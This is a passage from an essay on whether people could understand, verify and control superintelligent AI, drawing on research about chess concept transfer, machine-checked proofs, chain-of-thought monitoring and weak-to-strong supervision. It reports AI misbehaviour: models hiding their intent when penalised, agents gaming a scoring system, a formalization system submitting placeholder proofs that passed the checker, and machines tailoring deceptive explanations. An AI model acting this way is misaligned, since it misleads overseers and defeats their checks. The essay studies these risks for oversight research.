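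The conjecture covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. A superintelligence might not belong to the same class as people. The weak form also allows exceptions, so even if people understood 95% of a system's behaviour, the other 5% could include its decision to stop obeying them.

The opposite possibility is the subject of work by Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They ask whether language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, and they begin with how many distinctions are possible. Imagine a tiny network of ten units, each either on or off. It has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Every way of sorting those states into two groups is a possible distinction, so the number of distinctions is

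2^1,024 ≈ 10^308

Nobody could name more than a tiny fraction of these distinctions, but nearly all of them are arbitrary, and the network would use very few. Each one can also be described completely, if only by listing the states on one side of it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that in any real network, which is finite, the difficulty is the length of the description. A list of states does not explain what a distinction means, but this argument gives no reason to think that the meaning is beyond human understanding in principle.

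Their more useful point is that researchers can find a distinction inside a model, measure it and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it means. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. He can then sort red objects from the rest without ever seeing red. People might handle an alien concept in the same way, using a detector that signalled when the machine was using the concept, so that they could block or limit its use. The man depends on his wife's honesty, though, unless he buys an instrument that measures wavelengths.

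Nobody has yet shown that models have alien concepts. The evidence that they don't is also poor, because researchers mostly search for concepts they can already name, such as refusal or deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that concepts without a natural human description remain underexplored. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that appear reliably and affect what the model does, but for which every attempt at a stable description fails.

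Even a structure like that would only be a candidate for something beyond human understanding, since someone might understand it later. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes some chess concepts taken from a machine as "alien, but learnable". *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person has learned such a concept by asking them to predict where it applies in new cases. A pass would show that humans can understand the concept, but no number of failures could prove that they can't.

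### A trillion steps

An explanation can be impossible to follow in practice even if it contains no alien concepts. Suppose a machine justifies a decision with an argument of a trillion simple steps, and a person checks one step a second without sleeping. The check takes

10^12 / (60 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 32,000 years

Suppose an argument has a trillion steps, and a person could understand and check any one of them in a second. A million people who divided the steps equally and worked without breaks would finish in about 12 days, although none of them would understand the argument as a whole. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would need about 17 minutes. If people had written the checking program themselves and kept it simple, they could be confident that the conclusion followed, even though they wouldn't know why it did.

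Spot checks are less reliable. If 1% of the steps were wrong, a random sample of 500 would include at least one error more than 99% of the time. But if a hostile machine had planted a single false step among a trillion, a random sample of a million would have a one in a million chance of including it. Mathematicians have found ways to rewrite a proof so that any error shows up almost everywhere and a small sample is enough to find it, but these methods require a completely formal argument.

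Arguments about how to run a society are not formal. A machine might argue that a new tax would prevent a famine, and people might follow every step but still be unable to check the premises about harvests, prices and how farmers would respond. A program that checks logic cannot check those premises either. People would have to take their own measurements and wait at least a season to see what happened.

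### One-sided explanations

A gap in understanding can affect one side more than the other. Adults understand small children fairly well and can adjust what they tell them. In Yampolskiy's example, a five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about a seed and an egg, while a younger child may hear about a stork. A child could not tell that the first answer is simplified and the second is false.

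A superintelligence might understand people's questions perfectly and give clear, helpful answers at the right level. But people could still be unable to judge whether a simplified answer left out anything important, because they would need to know what it left out.

A much simpler system can show how this goes wrong. Yampolskiy imagines a program that decides on a mortgage by weighing 100 facts about the applicant and explains the decision by naming the one or two that mattered most. Suppose the program adds up points and rejects anyone whose total is below zero. The two most important facts add 5 points each, and each of the other 98 takes away 0.15. The total is

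2 × 5 − 98 × 0.15 = −4.7

A program might reject an applicant even though the two most important facts were both in the applicant's favour. An explanation that named only those two facts would be accurate, but it would not explain the decision because it would leave out the facts that counted against the applicant.

People can partly check decisions they don't understand. An applicant could change one answer at a time and see whether the decision changed. Patients who know no pharmacology can find out whether a drug works, and can ask a second doctor. These methods rely on repeated cases or on a second source with different interests. They are weakest for one-time, irreversible decisions, which an intelligence explosion might produce.

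A dishonest machine would make the problem worse, because it could use the same knowledge of people that helps it simplify well to lie convincingly. Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to be able to tailor false explanations to a particular listener's limits. People who could not tell a well-meant simplification from a manipulative one would have to judge the machine by other evidence, such as its record or its internal workings.

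### What people would lose if communication failed

A failure of communication would not by itself make people's subordination permanent. People could stop a system without understanding its reasons if they could still cut off its electricity. They have often controlled what they did not understand. They bred animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox a century before scientists discovered viruses. One definition of control that Yampolskiy (2020) collects from other writers in *On Controllability of AI* includes regaining control of a system that people cannot comprehend.

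Communicating well with a superior mind would not by itself free humans from its control. Conquered peoples have often spoken their rulers' language fluently and stayed conquered, and a machine might likewise understand every human objection and disregard it.

People would lose their peaceful means of regaining control, though not all to the same degree. Persuasion might remain the most usable, because a superior mind could understand human arguments even if humans could not understand its replies. But if it refused an appeal for reasons people could not follow, they would not know what to say next.

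Bargaining needs little communication. Herodotus describes Carthaginian merchants who traded on the African coast with people they never spoke to. The merchants left goods on the beach and withdrew, the local people left gold beside the goods, and the trade went ahead once both sides were satisfied. But each side had something the other wanted and could judge what it was getting. People dealing with a superintelligence might have nothing it wanted, and might be unable to tell whether it had kept its side of the deal.

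A mind beyond human understanding would do the most damage to informed consent. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing how to perform it, because the patient understands the likely results, knows the alternatives and can refuse. People could consent to machine rule in the same way, as long as they could recognise the results for themselves. If the choice depended on a concept humans could not understand, they could still agree, but they would not know what they had agreed to.

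If the machines offered to give control back, people might also have to ask for a simpler civilisation, with slower technology and institutions that humans could run. People would then really regain control, though perhaps at a great sacrifice, and some would probably prefer to leave the machines in charge.

If the machines stopped changing, time would help people with every obstacle to understanding them except true closure. The completely static order that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be the hardest to outlast, but people would have millions of years to study it if its rulers allowed them to. Machines that kept improving might stay ahead of human understanding for as long as they improved. Even closure might not be permanent, because McGinn defines it relative to a type of mind, and people might one day be able to change theirs.

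## What happens when people learn from or check superhuman systems

Researchers can already test whether people learn from machines that outperform them, and whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. Chess is a good place to start because machines have beaten the best players since the 1990s and it is easy to measure whether a new idea works.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

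AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers could still read many human concepts from its internal activity, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not.

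They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. AlphaZero examines many ways a game could continue and picks one. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present in the line AlphaZero picked than in a line it rejected. The researchers therefore searched for the simplest vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of the rejected line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

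Many of these vectors were useless, because they captured ideas people already had or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which they tested on positions it had not trained on. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the remaining concepts with the patterns in grandmasters' games and dropped 27.1% of them as not new enough. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

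Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
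| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The sample was only four people, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king just enough to make a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Players already knew each part of this plan, but the combination went against their usual principles. One player called another idea from the same concept "not natural".

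The grandmasters seem to have learned to use ideas that nobody could describe well, so people may be able to learn a machine concept even if they have no name for it. Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn some machine concepts, but they did not measure what share people could learn, because their filters kept only concepts that a weaker machine could learn from examples.

Later work on chess is less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". This poor match with existing human concepts doesn't show that people could not learn new ones. Human Go players have learned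 from superhuman programs, although they haven't caught up with them. Their play has improved since the programs appeared, according to research by Shin and colleagues (2023) cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from positions on a board, but people may need new vocabulary to learn in other subjects. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes coining words for concepts that people don't yet understand but could learn with some help.

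In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a small language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, using answers that shared a feature such as brevity or flattery. Afterwards they could use the word to request that kind of answer, and could ask the model what the word meant.

Researchers tested the model's definitions by putting each one into a request in place of the new word. On average, across seven simple concepts, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, and its definitions moved it 83% of the way. But one new word made the model use "like" as often as the training examples did, while the model's definition of that word produced only about a third of the effect, so people could control the behaviour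 with a word whose meaning the model had not fully explained.

In a stranger result, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" is nonsense to a person, but it cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of a different, much larger model from 37 sentences to four, so the two models shared a meaning for "lack" that English speakers don't.

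This is a small real example of a machine using a word in a way that people find opaque, yet Hewitt and colleagues worked out what the word did by trying it. The method is less well tested in the harder direction, where people learn from the machine. In most of the experiments, people chose the concept and taught the machine a word for it. To learn an unfamiliar concept from a superintelligence, they would need to find the concept and then recognise whether they had understood it.

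### Proofs that people can trust without reading

In mathematics, people can know that something is true without knowing why, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. Lean, a leading proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a large swarm of AI agents showed that an outside force can make a smooth three-dimensional flow break down in a finite time, and the Lean version of the proof ran to about 230,000 lines. Mathematicians expect this version of the problem to be much easier than the famous one, which has no outside force. They also disagreed about who deserved the credit. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician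 Charles Fefferman said that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the Lean proof at about 17 million lines. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to finish it, so most people who accept the result will never read the full proof. Alpöge also released an explanatory note, which is four pages long according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026).

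People can still be confident that a machine's proof is right, but they may not understand which assumptions it depends on or where else its method might apply. Park (2026) describes the difference in *Automation Without Understanding*: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." He accepts that machines may produce more and more of the proofs, but argues that people will still need years of training to interpret, test and extend them.

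So far, people have often managed to understand AI proofs after some extra work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. According to Park, nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into a form their colleagues could use. Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The magazine also reports on another AI proof that simply combined methods people had already tried.

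Poor writing can make an argument seem more alien than it is. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Alpöge and a colleague, Buckmaster, called one of their own first drafts "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Quanta Magazine reports that after Alpöge publicised another proof with a confusing explanation, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a clearer version and did the computations he needed to convince himself.

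These cases are evidence against alien concepts in mathematics, but not very strong evidence. The models learned from human mathematics and answered questions humans had asked, so most of their ideas were likely to be within human reach. A superintelligence that chose its own questions might produce mathematics with much less in common with ours.

Computer checking also leaves people with work that requires understanding. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, which critics of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof questioned. The Lean code is public, but according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, there was apparently still no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside the company had confirmed the match. Park describes an automated attempt to put the Erdős result into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so the system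 used placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and the people who caught this had to know what should have been there.

With good supervision, AI formalization can improve on human work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) directed AI agents that wrote a 126,367-line proof of a theorem in quantum complexity in 63 days. The checked version corrected errors in the published proof and strengthened its main result. Much of the project's design aimed to keep the formal statements matched to the intended ones.

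Arguments in ordinary prose are much less reliable. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, about half of them unverified. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed. People can confirm a specific mistake once a machine has pointed it out, even if they would have struggled to find it, but they have a harder time confirming a report that there are no mistakes.

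### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read it and may notice a bad intention before the model acts on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a weaker model could effectively monitor a stronger one this way. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggested that the method might be one of the few tools people would have for overseeing superhuman systems.

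OpenAI found that when developers penalised models for bad thoughts in their written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Developers who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning therefore have to avoid penalising what it contains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, called this method promising but imperfect. It warned that the method could also stop working if models' reasoning drifted away from readable English or moved from words into the network's internal numbers.

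By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was progressively diminishing. He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
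- Models have become much smarter even when they write down no reasoning at all.

None of these requires a concept that humans could never grasp. The first two make the written record less trustworthy, and the third makes it less complete. The effect on oversight could be much the same as if the model's thoughts were alien, but the problem may be easier to fix. Pachocki hopes to restore some of what people are losing by training monitors that also have access to the network's internal activity. If this works, people would rely less on reading a model's reasoning themselves and more on another AI system to read it for them.

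### Weak teachers and strong students

Supervising a superintelligence would mean giving useful feedback to a system that knows far more than its supervisors. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model teach a stronger one. Anthropic's April 2026 study was an experiment of this kind, in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and human researchers recovered 23%.

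The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the strong student had four billion. On the main task, they had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher's labels were often wrong, so a student that copied them would inherit the teacher's mistakes. The measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

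The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. They were far more capable than either of the models they studied. Their success suggests that a strong model can already contain most of the right answers, and that a good method can bring them out using weak and unreliable hints. This is encouraging for people who might one day have to teach systems more capable than they are.

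However, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a scoring system that held the correct answers. Nobody would have the correct answers for a superintelligence's most important decisions. People could develop a method on questions they could already answer, but they would have to hope that it also worked on these decisions.

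Tests of whether the agents' methods transferred had mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. One of the top methods gained half a point, within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. They tested only one idea at that scale and suspect that they drew out the model's judgements badly, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models.

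Some agents also gamed the scoring, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those entries. People could still understand what the agents had done and why, but Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" whose ideas are much harder to verify.

A later study got better transfer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude's fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had used to develop them. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for human researchers. This is progress on supervising somewhat larger models, but nobody knows how large the step from people to a superintelligence would be.

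### Checking without understanding

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime factors of 1,000,036,000,099 by trying every smaller prime in turn takes more than 78,000 divisions. Anyone who is given the answer can check it with one multiplication:

1,000,003 × 1,000,033 = 1,000,036,000,099

Park proposes using this advantage in oversight. When an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, he would require the system to state its most important claims in a form that independent programs could check. People could then reject a claim that failed the check, however persuasive the system's explanation was. He accepts that a valid proof could still start from false premises or answer a badly chosen question.

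The approach works best when people can say in advance what counts as success, such as a bridge carrying a certain weight or a theorem following from its axioms. It fails when nobody can write the test. No check comparable to multiplying two primes can show that a new constitution will be good for people in 200 years, or that an AI system has no hidden aim that it would act on only after gaining power. To rule out a hidden aim, people would need to rule out behaviour in situations they might be unable to imagine or safely create.

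Checking a superintelligence's work can keep people in charge of many tasks without keeping them in charge of civilisation's direction. A government could verify every design the superintelligence produced and still depend on it to decide what was worth building. To choose that direction, people would need to understand what each option would mean for them, but not all the engineering.

### Chains of intermediaries

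If a superintelligence were too advanced for people to communicate with directly, a chain of AI systems might act as intermediaries. Each would be slightly more capable than the one below it, and would explain and check the one above. People would deal directly only with the least capable system, which they might understand fairly well.

The chess system QUEEN is one example of how a language model could link people to a more capable system. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a strong chess network that can choose moves but cannot explain them. They first trained the connection with questions such as which pieces could attack the king, because a program could verify the answers. After further training, QUEEN could explain its moves in English, and its estimated rating on one chess website's scale was 2697,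 close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

Other language models judged those explanations fluent, but a fluent explanation of a good move might not describe what actually led the chess network to choose it. This hardly matters in chess, since a player can test the advice by playing on. But if a superintelligence sought control of the power grid, accepting a plausible but wrong explanation of why could be disastrous.

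A chain could also fail because one step was too large, so that the weaker system could no longer judge the stronger one. Adding more steps would make each one smaller, but would create more places for something to go wrong. Suppose there are ten links, and each has a 3% chance of missing a serious deception by the system above. The chance that all ten work is

0.97^10 ≈ 74%

If two independent checkers watched each link, and only one had to notice the deception, the chance would rise to about 99%. But this assumes that the checkers fail independently. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same things, and so might models from different companies if they were trained on similar data. The checkers might also share an interest in deceiving people.

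At the bottom of the chain, people would still have to decide whether to trust the first system. They could test it on questions they could answer themselves, compare it with rival systems and examine its internal workings. They could also keep old models with long records of good behaviour, so they would not have to start again whenever a newer link failed. During an intelligence explosion, though, developers might add stronger systems at the top before anyone had tested the links below.
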